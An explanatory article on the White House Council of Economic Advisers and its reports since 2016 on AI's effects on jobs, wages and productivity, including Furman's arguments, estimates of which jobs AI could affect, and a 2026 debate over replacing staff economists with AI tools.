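# The White House Council of Economic Advisers on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence

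## The Council of Economic Advisers and its reports on AI

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) is a small group of economists in the White House who advise the president on economic policy. Since 2016 the Council has published analyses of artificial intelligence (AI) under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden, and now Trump again. They deal mostly with how AI will affect jobs and wages, and how much it might speed up economic growth.

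### What the Council is

Congress created the Council in the Employment Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 20 February 1946. The Great Depression was a recent memory, and the first version of the bill went much further than the final one. Senator James Murray wanted the federal government to ensure that anyone looking for work could find it, and the president to draw up a national budget of production and employment every year. The House struck out both provisions. The final act committed the government to promoting "maximum employment, production and purchasing power", required an annual *Economic Report of the President*, and created a council to help write it. The Council of Economic Advisers (2016) recounted this history in a chapter for its seventieth anniversary and called the act's immediate practical consequences modest.

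Congress wanted three advisers instead of one, partly because many members thought the executive branch had grown too strong under Franklin Roosevelt. The president appoints all three. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Senate must confirm the chair, but a 2012 change removed that requirement for the other two. The Council's duties are to help prepare the Economic Report, gather and interpret information about the economy, appraise federal programs, recommend policies, and conduct any studies the president requests. It cannot issue regulations and has no grants or programs to administer.

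The Council's influence depends largely on whether the president listens to its advice, but it also has a more routine way to affect policy. It chairs the "Troika", a forecasting group that also includes the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. That budget uses the Troika's forecasts, so the Council's view of future productivity can affect the government's deficit projections.

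The Economic Report is the Council's main regular publication. The president sends it to Congress no later than ten days after the budget, according to the Government Publishing Office's catalog entry, *Economic Report Of The President 2026* (2026). The Council writes most of the volume. In the 2016 edition, the president's report filled about six pages at the front, and the Council's annual report filled the chapters that followed.

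In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, put its staff at about 35 people, most of them temporary. He counted about ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and roughly ten junior staff, who were often on their way to a Ph.D. or in the middle of one. According to the Council's recruitment page, most senior economists stay for an academic year, and most research assistants for one or two. Steven Braun, who has directed its macroeconomic forecasting since 1996, is an exception. Brett Matsumoto is more typical. The same page listed him in mid-2026 as a senior economist on leave from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and in August the Senate approved him to run that bureau, as Mutikani reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (2026). With terms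 this short, few of the economists who worked on AI at the Council in 2016 can still have been there for its next major piece on the subject in 2019.

Two neighboring White House offices also work on AI and the economy. One is the National Economic Council, whose similar name can cause confusion. President Bill Clinton created it by executive order in January 1993 to coordinate economic policymaking across the government and monitor how agencies carry out the policies. Its members include the president, much of the cabinet and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Clinton's order left the older council its "traditional analytic, forecasting and advisory functions". Furman, who worked at both, describes the National Economic Council as more strategic and political. Its staff spend much of their day running meetings and building coalitions, while most staff at the Council of Economic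 Advisers analyze data and write.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress established in 1976, advises the president on science and technology and helps coordinate federal research. It deals with AI as a whole, including research funding and safety, while the Council focuses on how AI affects wages, employment and output.

The Council is also part of the president's team, and its anniversary chapter listed "helping to advance the President's economic agenda" among its four functions. Jared Bernstein, Biden's last chair, said that when new economic data come out, White House officials mostly want to know how they fit "our narrative, our agenda" (quoted in Irwin, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, 2026). At his Senate hearing in June 2026, Christopher Phelan, Trump's nominee for chair, declined to directly answer senators' questions about recent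 inflation data and the effect of tariffs on consumers (Volkova, *CEA nominee pressed on inflation, tariffs during Senate hearing*, 2026).

The work on AI also leans toward the views of the sitting president. In December 2016 Obama's Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help people whom automation would hurt. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Council of Economic Advisers, credited the Trump administration with laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", partly through deregulation. The recommendations are likely to change with the president, but the underlying economics has historically changed less. Charles Schultze, who chaired the Council under Jimmy Carter, wrote in 1996 that councils of both parties had given similar advice on a wide range of microeconomic questions. If that still holds, a finding about AI that Democratic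 and Republican councils share deserves more trust than one that suits a single president's program.

### The reports and who led the Council

The 2016 Economic Report, which came out that February, already had a chapter on technology and innovation. AI became a subject of its own in the summer. The main items since then are these:

- 7 July and 12 December 2016: Furman gave two speeches under the title "Is This Time Different? The Opportunities and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence", first at New York University and then at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. He set AI against the history of earlier automation.
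- 20 December 2016: The White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a joint report on how policy should respond to automation. Furman was still chair.
- March 2019: Chapter 7 of the Economic Report was *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence while Mitigating Cyber Threats* (2019), with Kevin Hassett as chair. The Council expected the most disruption in routine and manual work.
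- 5 December 2022: The Council released a study with the European Union, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces* (2022). Cecilia Rouse was chair.
- 21 March 2024: Chapter 7 of the Economic Report was *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under Bernstein, the Council adapted standard economic models to ask when firms will adopt AI and what that could do to workers.
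- July 2024: Bernstein's Council followed with *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an attempt to measure which workers AI could affect. Biden's executive order on AI had required work of this kind, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted.
- 14 January 2025: In the *AI Talent Report* (2025), also from Bernstein's Council, the economists counted graduates with AI-relevant degrees and discussed how to get more of them.
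- January 2026: The Council published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), on AI and the gap in growth between countries. Pierre Yared was acting chair.
- April 2026: Chapter 5 of the Economic Report was *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a catalog of AI's development and of the American lead in it. Yared was still acting chair.

The Council's *Reports, Issue Briefs & Speeches* lists the dates of both speeches, and *Statements and Speeches of Jason Furman*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRASER archive, gives the dates of Furman's tenure. Hassett had left by 31 December 2019, when Tomas Philipson signed the Council's *Report to the President on the Activities of the Council* (2020) as acting chairman.

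The Council's leadership has been less stable since Trump returned to office. The Senate confirmed Stephen Miran as chairman on 12 March 2025, according to the open encyclopedia Surf Wiki, but none of the main AI reports dates from his time. Yared, a professor at Columbia Business School, was acting chair by 20 January 2026, when he spoke at the event that Meridian described in *Corporate Council Annual Meeting with Dr. Pierre Yared* (2026). A Council web page that linked to the 2026 Economic Report listed him as acting chair, so he still held the post after the report came out. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump picks a University of Minnesota professor to lead his economic council* (2026) reports that Trump then picked Phelan, a University of Minnesota economist, and that Yared returned to Columbia. By mid-2026 Phelan was vice chairman, the member who by law stands in when no chairman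 is present. An acting chair whom the Senate had not confirmed for the job therefore led the Council through both of its 2026 AI publications.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days before the study with the European Union appeared. Economists therefore wrote that study and everything before it on the list without having seen the public use a general-purpose chatbot, and had to reason about AI from industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. Five of the items date from the 25 months between March 2024 and April 2026. The December 2016 report appeared a month before Obama left office, and the *AI Talent Report* six days before Biden did, which left each administration little time to act on its report.

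Staff from five offices wrote the December 2016 report, which is often attributed to the Council alone. It followed OSTP's October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a broader survey of the technology and the government's role in it. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the White House publish a second report, on the economic effects, by the end of the year. The five offices that wrote the second report were the Council, OSTP, the National Economic Council, OMB and the Domestic Policy Council, which coordinates policy on subjects such as education and health. All are part of the Executive Office of the President, the agencies that directly serve the president. The proposals on training and help for displaced workers were thus the joint position of the Council, which mainly analyzes policy, and offices that make it.

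### Five economic ideas

**Labor productivity** is output per hour worked. If ten bakers work eight hours each and bake 800 loaves in total, they produce ten loaves per hour worked. If the owner buys a bigger oven and the same bakers make 960 loaves in the same hours, labor productivity rises by 20 percent, to twelve loaves an hour. The increase comes from each baker having more equipment to work with, which economists call capital deepening, and not from harder work.

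**Total factor productivity** is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Go back to the old oven and the original 800 loaves, and suppose the bakers find a better way of scheduling the dough. They bake 880 loaves with the same hours and the same equipment. The extra 10 percent is a gain in total factor productivity. For a whole economy, economists usually separate the two sources with a simple equation:

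growth in labor productivity = growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour worked

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If α is one third and capital per hour worked grows by 3 percent a year, the added capital accounts for one percentage point of growth. If labor productivity grew by 2 percent that year, the other point is growth in total factor productivity. Because this figure is a remainder, it also includes any error in measuring capital. The distinction matters for AI because a company that installs new servers is adding capital, whereas a company that finds a better way to use its existing computers and workers is raising total factor productivity.

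Forecasting either one is hard, and the Council's own economists underestimated the computer boom of the 1990s shortly before it took off. Laura Tyson, chair from 1993 to 1995, recalled in the anniversary chapter that the Clinton administration's first forecasts assumed labor productivity growth of around 1.2 percent a year, which was the consensus among economists. Later in the decade the rate reached 3 percent, helped by cheap computers and heavy business investment.

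The **labor share** is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to the owners of capital. If the bakery has $2,000 a day left after paying for flour and power, and $1,200 of it goes to the ten bakers, the labor share is 60 percent. Then the owner installs a machine and lets two bakers go. The bakery now has $2,200 a day left, and the remaining eight bakers get $1,000 of it. Each baker's pay has risen from $120 to $125, but the labor share has dropped to about 45 percent. Productivity and pay per worker can both rise while workers as a group receive a smaller part of the total.

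**Skill-biased technical change** is technological change that raises demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones. A law office that buys document-search software may need fewer clerks to fetch files, while each lawyer can take on more cases and becomes more valuable to the firm. Lawyers' pay then rises relative to clerks' pay, though clerks' pay may also rise, only more slowly. AI may not follow this pattern. Furman argued in 2026 that it threatens mathematicians more than people in many other disciplines, and that the threat depends on the kind of work a job involves, whatever the skill or seniority of the person doing it.

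Headlines about jobs "at risk" can obscure the difference between **exposure** and **displacement**. Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Displacement is the loss of a particular job to a machine, whether or not the worker finds another. Exposure varies among the Council's own jobs. Furman, who was a junior economist there in the 1990s, thinks that AI directed by senior people could now do 95 percent of what he did then. The chair's job is much less exposed because it consists largely of meetings, briefings and testimony to Congress.

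People who have worked at the Council disagree about whether the junior economists would lose their jobs. Furman believes that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council did when he ran it. Casey Mulligan, who served there in Trump's first term, built AI tools at two federal offices and, as Irwin reported, found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because better and faster research brought in more requests. Furman also expects most junior staff at the National Economic Council to be safer from AI than some senior economists at the Council, although the two offices hire similar people. He doubts that measures of exposure to AI will capture this difference.

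## The argument from economic history in Furman's speeches and the 2016 report

In a speech at New York University on 7 July 2016, Furman said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. He also expected AI to hold down some people's pay and keep others out of work for long periods, because he thought earlier automation had helped to do both. He returned to the subject at the National Academies on 12 December, and a White House report eight days later made much the same case. Furman set out the argument most fully after he had left government, in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...* (2017), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

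### Too little productivity growth

The December talk, *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016), opened with old fears about machines. Furman showed a January 2016 news story about robots taking jobs, then similar newspaper stories from 1980, 1960 and 1935, and finally a reward poster from 1812, when the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines, were active near Leeds. He then showed a chart of the US unemployment rate since 1901. The rate had swung widely but had not risen permanently, despite two centuries of worry about machines.

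Furman then turned to slow productivity growth, which he thought was the country's actual problem. US output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 but by only 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005, according to the December 2016 White House report. Productivity growth slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. Output per hour doubles in about 28 years at the faster US rate and in about 70 years at the slower one.

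Some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of new technology. Furman agreed that they missed some, but pointed out that they had also missed a lot between 1996 and 2006, when the web, online shopping and mobile email spread. Productivity growth had also slowed in industries whose output is easy to measure. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had found that robots added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, a little over a tenth of the total. That was too little to offset whatever was slowing productivity elsewhere, and AI was still too new to have had much effect. Half of Furman's final slide was headed "We Need More AI" and listed basic research, training for AI specialists and more competition among the ways to get it.

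### Why the past was not reassuring

Furman accepted the usual answer to people who fear automation, which is that it has never ended work. Agriculture employed almost half of American workers in 1870 and under 2 percent by 2016, yet over long periods about 95 percent of the people who wanted a job could find one.

But he argued that the labor market had managed this because wages had adjusted. If machines reduce the demand for a group of workers, those workers can still find jobs, provided their pay falls far enough relative to everyone else's. In 1975 full-time workers with only a high school education earned over 70 percent as much as those with a college degree, but by 2016 they earned just over 50 percent as much. He told his New York audience that people might keep their jobs in the age of AI only "because we are willing to do them for lower wages". The Washington Examiner's *Obama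 adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) quoted the line and gave his example of grocery stores replacing cashiers with kiosks.

In the 19th century, technology reduced the advantage of skill, because factories combined machines with less-skilled labor and undercut well-paid artisans. The White House report covered both this period and the computer era, and predicted that AI would resemble the computer era because the studies then available found that low-paid jobs were the easiest to automate. Its forecast of rising inequality therefore depended heavily on those studies, since history alone could have supported the opposite conclusion.

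Furman's second piece of evidence was the labor force participation rate, the share of a group that is working or looking for work. Among men aged 25 to 54, it fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. The unemployment rate does not show this because it leaves out people who have stopped looking. The fall was steepest for men with no more than a high school education, whose relative pay was also falling. If these men had lost interest in working, employers would have had to pay more to attract the ones who remained. Lower relative pay and lower participation together suggest that employers wanted fewer of them.

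Furman looked at men because the movement of women into paid work after the Second World War outweighed any effect of technology on women's labor force participation. Women's participation had also begun to fall around 2000, again mostly among the less educated.

This is good evidence that demand for less-educated workers fell, but weaker evidence that automation was the reason. Furman wrote only that technology "may partly account" for the decline, and that globalization had probably contributed. The fall from 98 to 89 percent doesn't show how large a decline a new wave of automation would cause.

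Furman worried that "this time could be the same", reversing the usual question of whether AI is different from earlier technology. Economists who say that displaced workers will find new jobs are describing a long-run equilibrium, which an economy reaches once everyone has adjusted. Furman warned that the "short run" before then could last for decades, and that new technologies could keep arriving before workers had adjusted to the old ones. Labor force participation among men had been falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year. Another twenty years at that pace would take it from 89 percent to around 85, without any sudden wave of layoffs.

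### "Technology is not destiny"

The 2016 report also made a more hopeful argument. Rich countries had access to much the same technology, but the share of income going to the top 1 percent had risen further in the United States than in other major economies, and men's labor force participation had fallen further than almost anywhere else. Policies and institutions must therefore explain some of the difference. Unions, minimum wages and the supply of educated workers all affect pay.

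The White House paid particular attention to active labor market programs, which help people find work through training or job-search assistance. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on them in 2014, compared with an average of 0.6 percent among other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. US spending as a share of GDP had fallen by more than half in 30 years.

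The comparison is fair evidence against the view that technology alone determines labor market outcomes, though countries with access to the same machines may adopt them at different speeds. It does not show that spending more on these programs would raise participation. Mexico spent the least of any country in the report's chart and Japan was near the bottom, yet both had some of the highest male participation rates. Denmark spent the most and Finland the third most, and both were in the lower third for participation. Across the 31 countries that appear in both charts, the rank correlation between spending and participation is almost exactly zero. The programs could still work, since governments may spend more on them where jobs are scarce. Researchers would need to follow similar people with and without the help to find out.

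The report also gave a less obvious reason to doubt that technology has a fixed direction. Companies gain the most from replacing expensive labor. In the 1800s that meant skilled artisans, and by 2016 it increasingly meant college graduates, whose pay advantage had grown for decades. The White House gave two examples: imaging systems that let less-specialized staff make diagnoses, and tax software that let ordinary preparers replace certified accountants. This argument fits poorly with the report's main forecast that automation would keep hurting less-skilled workers, and judging by Furman's recent experience, it may have been more accurate.

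### The three policy strategies

The first strategy was to invest in AI, mainly through federal research, a larger and more diverse AI workforce, and policies to protect competition. The White House thought a large company with most of a market's customer data might use AI to improve its products so quickly that no new company could catch up.

The second was education and training, from preschool to free community college. The best-known number here concerns job training. The main federal program had about $3 billion a year and trained about 175,000 people. Matching Germany's spending as a share of GDP would take $18 billion, and at $6,000 a person the calculation is

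$15 billion ÷ $6,000 = 2.5 million more people trained each year

This calculation assumes that every new dollar is spent on training. The existing program spent about $17,000 for each person trained, largely because it paid for other services as well. At that rate, the extra $15 billion would train about 875,000 people. The calculation also doesn't estimate how many of the 2.5 million would get better jobs. The White House cited encouraging but modest evidence that job-search help usually got people back to work one to two weeks sooner.

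The third strategy was to help workers through the transition and strengthen their bargaining power. It included a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital income, but the proposals closest to Furman's worry about a long short run were these two:

- **Wage insurance.** Experienced workers who lost their jobs earned at least 10 percent less on average in their next ones, and those with more than 20 years in the old job lost nearly a quarter. The government would replace up to half of the loss. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 a year could get up to $5,000. Because the money would come only with a new job, it would encourage people to take one instead of giving up.
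- **Longer unemployment benefits.** Every state would offer 26 weeks, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high or jobs were disappearing quickly. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received benefits at the time, and fewer than 20 states had enough in reserve to get through one year of recession.

Obama had already proposed many of these policies for other reasons, and the White House said most of them would be important even without AI. This made them a reasonable choice for a government that did not know how fast AI would advance, but it also meant that the economic analysis gave little basis for choosing among them. The report recommended a "more aggressive policy response" if job losses went far beyond anything in the past, but it gave no threshold for starting one and no estimate of the cost.

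Policy researchers are still making similar arguments. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted programs over sweeping intervention.

### The dispute over a universal basic income

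A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. By 2016 its supporters included Charles Murray on the right, the former union leader Andy Stern on the left, and people in the technology industry. Furman opposed using it to replace existing programs such as food assistance and Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people on low incomes. In his July speech, which the White House report excerpted, he argued that AI would not make most people unemployable. Instead, they would lack the right skills or struggle to find suitable jobs, and training would address those problems more directly than cash. He did not want a policy based on "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

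Furman left that phrase out of the 2017 chapter and added an argument about who would get the money. Suppose a government has $100 to spend on ten people and gives $20 to each of the five poorest. If it instead divides the $100 equally, each person gets $10, and the five poorest receive half as much as before. He also cited research showing that critics had exaggerated how much existing programs discourage work, and that some programs improve the later health and earnings of children whose families they help.

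According to Furman, supporters of a basic income say it would be simpler, fairer and less distorting than the present system. Their best answer to his arithmetic is that the government could give all ten people $20 and collect an extra $20 from each of the five richest. The poorest five would be as well off as under the targeted program, and nobody would have to prove they were poor. The case is stronger because, by the White House's own figures, more than two thirds of unemployed people were getting no unemployment benefits. People also need something to live on in the short run if it can last for decades.

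Furman had partly anticipated this. He wrote that a universal payment large enough for the poorest households would be difficult without much higher taxes, and total spending in the example does double, to $200. So his argument is strong against replacing the safety net within today's budget, but much weaker against a basic income funded by higher taxes on the rich. His first objection also holds only if most people can still find jobs.

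### "The End of Work?"

The White House's 2016 report included a box titled "The End of Work?" on the possibility that AI might replace human thinking. Earlier machines had replaced muscle or sped up calculation, which left people to do the thinking. If AI replaced that too, the question would be whether it helps many workers at all, rather than which workers it helps. The report cited early signs in translation, basic writing and music composition.

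The 2016 report said that if machines ended the need for most labor, society would have to find some way other than wages to distribute income. It also described a less extreme outcome, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee called "superstar-biased technological change". Skill-biased change benefits a large group of educated workers, but in this case most of the gains go to a tiny number of people, because in digital markets the best product can serve nearly everyone at little extra cost.

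The White House called this scenario speculative. In their cover letter, Furman and the other officials judged it "unlikely" that machines would match or exceed human intelligence across the board in the next 20 years. That judgment made training look like a sensible main response and supported Furman's first objection to a basic income. The forecast runs until 2036, but some of the reasoning behind it is now outdated. In 2017 Furman still thought people had a substantial advantage in creativity, social intelligence and general intelligence, and noted that even the most popular translation software was less accurate than a human translator.

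### Furman and the 20 economists

In October 2026 Furman had just launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis that he built in his spare time, with some help from research assistants and a great deal from Anthropic's Claude. Irwin reported in *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026) that work on this scale used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Furman told him that if he were running the Council and had to choose between 20 staff with current or future Ph.D.s and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". People would still have to handle meetings, the press and Congress. But he thought AI was now faster and more reliable at most of the work, though not yet as creative as the best humans.

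Many of his former colleagues disagreed. Bernstein thought AI was bad at sensing what the people in a room were thinking and feeling, which he considered the most important skill in a White House. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked for Furman at the Council, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. She wrote, in one of the posts Irwin collected, that Furman's own staff had gone on to found the Yale Budget Lab and run economic policy at the Treasury. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, liked being able to work without depending on anyone, but feared that a shortage of young experts would leave AI to supply the ideas as well. The most direct evidence against Furman came from Mulligan, who had needed more economists after building AI tools, though his experience covered only two offices.

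Furman replied on 1 November. He regretted choosing an example that had closed off the conversation he wanted to start, but he did not withdraw the claim. He now thought 20 had probably been too low, given his estimate that the Council could manage with about ten people. They would spend much of their time talking to other economists, inside and outside the government, to test and sell their ideas. He also separated two questions that the argument had conflated, whether AI could reproduce what the Council *did* under him and what the Council should do in future. He was fairly confident that the answer to the first was yes. On the second, he thought the issue was whether AI should replace people, even where it could.

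Sahm's fullest answer, in a Bloomberg Opinion column, was mostly about that second question. According to 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese summary of the dispute, she argued that the Council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo, while on the Council's staff in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Staff on leave from universities have less to lose by saying no than political appointees do, and Sahm had often seen the newest staff notice that something was wrong.

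She also recalled the president asking why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. She wrote that AI would have sped up the data work, but that nobody had a good answer for it to find. She accepted that it could free up time and catch mistakes, and wanted the Council to use it to improve rather than shrink.

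Furman's evidence is strongest on using AI to produce analysis, and it has kept growing. In a podcast from 18 November 2026, *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, he discussed a system he had built that chooses a question, finds data, writes a paper and sends it through its own referees. That morning he had typed one sentence about the UK minimum wage, and three hours later, after teaching a class and eating lunch, he had a 90-page paper. His host, Scott Wallsten, asked how anyone in government would decide which studies to believe once every side in a debate could produce them overnight.

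## Estimates of which jobs AI could affect

The White House's 2016 forecast of rising inequality drew on two studies with very different estimates of how many jobs machines could do. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk over the next decade or two. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, put the figure at 9 percent. The White House presented the two figures as a range. For comparison, it noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while other businesses added slightly more.

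### Whole occupations or separate tasks

Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. AI researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702, giving each occupation a probability of automation. They counted everyone in an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70 percent.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did at work. People with the same job title often do different things, and many do something that is hard to automate. Suppose there are 100,000 bookkeepers and their occupation has a 75 percent probability of automation. Frey and Osborne would count all 100,000. If 85,000 of them also spend much of the week advising clients, the OECD method might count only the other 15,000. Across hundreds of occupations, this difference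 in method eliminates most of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate.

The OECD's 9 percent figure can miss jobs lost to partial automation. If software takes over half the work of ten bookkeepers, their employer may keep all ten or only five, and the figure leaves out those five lost jobs because none of the ten was fully automatable. Both studies also estimated what machines could do, without considering whether employers would find it worth paying for.

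By 2019 the Council preferred the task-based view. It cited research showing that most occupations had some tasks suited to machine learning, but few if any consisted entirely of such tasks.

### The wage figures

The Council grouped Frey and Osborne's occupations by hourly wage and reported figures of 83 percent for jobs paying under $20, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more. According to the text of the December 2016 report, 83 percent of the jobs in the lowest group would come under pressure from automation. But the chart's axis is labeled "Median Probability of Automation", which is a different quantity.

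If five low-wage occupations of equal size had automation probabilities of 60, 65, 83, 90 and 95 percent, the median would be 83 percent, but only three of the five would be above Frey and Osborne's cutoff of 70 percent, so the share of jobs at high risk would be 60 percent. The Council first published the three figures as probabilities in the February 2016 Economic Report, so the axis is probably right and the text wrong. Low-paid jobs still look much more automatable than well-paid ones, but it does not follow that 83 percent of low-paid jobs were under threat.

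The OECD estimates by education showed the same pattern. Among American workers who had not finished high school, 44 percent had highly automatable jobs, compared with 19 percent of high school graduates and 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree. This is weaker confirmation than an independent study would provide, because Arntz and her colleagues used Frey and Osborne's ratings to work out which tasks were automatable. If the AI researchers in 2013 had misjudged what computers would be able to do, both studies would be wrong in the same direction.

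### Counting the drivers

The Council also made its own estimate of how many jobs self-driving vehicles could affect. It took six groups of workers who mainly drive and multiplied the size of each by a "replacement weight", the share of those jobs that the technology might threaten or substantially alter.

| Drivers | Jobs, 2015 | Weight | Jobs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1,678,280 | 0.80–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
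| Light trucks and delivery | 826,510 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School buses | 505,560 | 0.30–0.40 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed | 364,000 | 0.90–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxis | 180,960 | 0.60–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
| City and intercity buses | 168,620 | 0.60–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

The weights depend on what a driver does besides driving. School bus drivers also look after children, so their weight is low, while the Council thought long-distance truckers did little besides drive. Drivers of heavy trucks make up 61 percent of the lower total and 54 percent of the higher one. The two kinds of truck together account for about three quarters of the gap between the totals. The Council chose the weights based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology, so the totals largely reflect its judgment of how much of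 a trucker's job is driving.

The estimate of 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs is a gross count, which does not subtract any new jobs that cheaper transport might create. The Council gave no date for the changes, warning only that they could take years or decades. The figure includes part-time work, and the number of self-employed drivers was an extrapolation from Uber's early growth. In May 2023 the government's occupational survey counted just over 2 million heavy-truck drivers, more than in 2015. This does not refute an estimate that has no date, but it does show that employment can grow for years even when many jobs are counted as threatened.

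The Council also worried that truck and delivery drivers, who earned more than other people with the same education, might not earn that premium in another job.

### The 2019 reply

Under Hassett, the Council of Economic Advisers argued that a "narrow, static focus" on possible job losses was misleading, using vehicles as an example. When technology reduces the labor needed for each unit of output, the industry's prices also fall, so customers buy more. Employment in the industry can rise or fall, depending on how strongly demand responds.

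Suppose a delivery industry has 100 workers who carry 1,000 loads a day at $100 each. New technology lets 80 workers carry the same loads, and the price drops to $80. Each load now takes 0.08 workers:

- If customers respond weakly and order 1,100 loads, the industry needs 1,100 × 0.08 = 88 workers.
- If they respond strongly and order 1,400 loads, it needs 1,400 × 0.08 = 112 workers.

The threshold is 1,250 loads, where customers spend the same $100,000 as before. Economists call demand price elastic when a lower price makes customers spend more in total. Farming is the classic example of the opposite. It lost most of its workers as it became more productive, because people spend less of their budget on food when it gets cheaper.

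The example assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labor per load. If wages are only half the cost, the price might drop only to $90. Customers would still have to order 1,250 loads to keep everyone employed, but those loads would now cost them $112,500. Jobs could therefore disappear even if demand is price elastic in the Council's sense.

The Council's evidence for elastic demand came from ride-hailing. Smartphone apps had taken over the work of taxi dispatchers, rides had become cheaper, and the number of drivers had grown sharply, with Uber alone adding 460,000 in three years. But each extra ride still needed a driver, which would not be true with self-driving cars. At the lower weight for heavy trucks, 0.80, companies could move the same freight with a fifth of the drivers, so freight would have to grow fivefold to keep them all employed. At a weight of 1.0, no amount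 of growth in freight would preserve driving jobs. The argument from elastic demand works better for people whose labor is still needed, such as mechanics and warehouse staff.

The Council accepted that many workers would need new skills, citing a World Economic Forum survey of firms that found at least 54 percent of employees would need significant retraining by 2022. The people most likely to lose their jobs were often the least able to pay tuition or go without wages while they studied, which is a good reason for public support. Because nobody could predict which industries AI would disrupt, the Council preferred flexible programs to ones for particular industries. The survey is evidence that firms expected to need different skills, but it doesn't show that training would get a displaced truck driver into one of the new jobs, such as the unfilled cybersecurity positions that the Council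 considered the greatest opportunity.

### Exposure and difficulty in 2024

By 2024 chatbots could write and summarize, and Bernstein's Council built a new measure. The Council of Economic Advisers started with O*NET, a Department of Labor database that rates how important 41 work activities are in each occupation. Following earlier work at the Pew Research Center, it classed 16 of these activities as highly exposed to AI. It put the ratings on a common scale and calculated:

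exposure = average importance of the 16 exposed activities − average importance of the other 25

The Council classified occupations in the top quarter of exposure scores as highly exposed, and they employed 20 percent of workers. That percentage depends on the cutoff. The scores have no natural break, and a lower cutoff would have produced a larger percentage. Comparisons between groups are more informative, and the Council found that they changed little when it moved the cutoff.

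The Council then considered how difficult the exposed activities were, again using ratings from O*NET. On the scale for checking compliance with rules, reviewing a form for completeness scores 1, evaluating a complicated insurance claim scores 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court scores 6. The Council assumed that difficult work costs more to automate fully, so firms would use AI to assist the people doing it. Airline pilots and proofreaders are both highly exposed, but only the pilots' work is difficult by this measure. About 10 percent of workers were in highly exposed jobs with low difficulty, and the Council called them "potentially AI-vulnerable" in its July 2024 follow-up.

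| Workers | Highly exposed | Exposed, low difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| Less than high school | 11% | 9% |
| High school graduate | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

Exposure to AI was highest among workers with lower-middle earnings. More than a third of workers in the third and fourth tenths of the occupational pay scale were highly exposed, but so were more than a quarter of those in the top two tenths. Office and transportation jobs had the largest concentrations of vulnerable workers. Many of the lowest-paid manual jobs had little exposure.

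The 2016 wage pattern therefore only partly held in 2024. People who had not finished high school were by far the most at risk in the OECD study, but they were the least exposed group in 2024. Well-paid and educated workers still looked safer than those in the lower middle, but only because the second step assumes that difficult work is hard to automate. Before that step, college graduates were more exposed than high school graduates. The Council, like the White House in 2016, also pointed out that firms would save more by automating the work of highly paid people.

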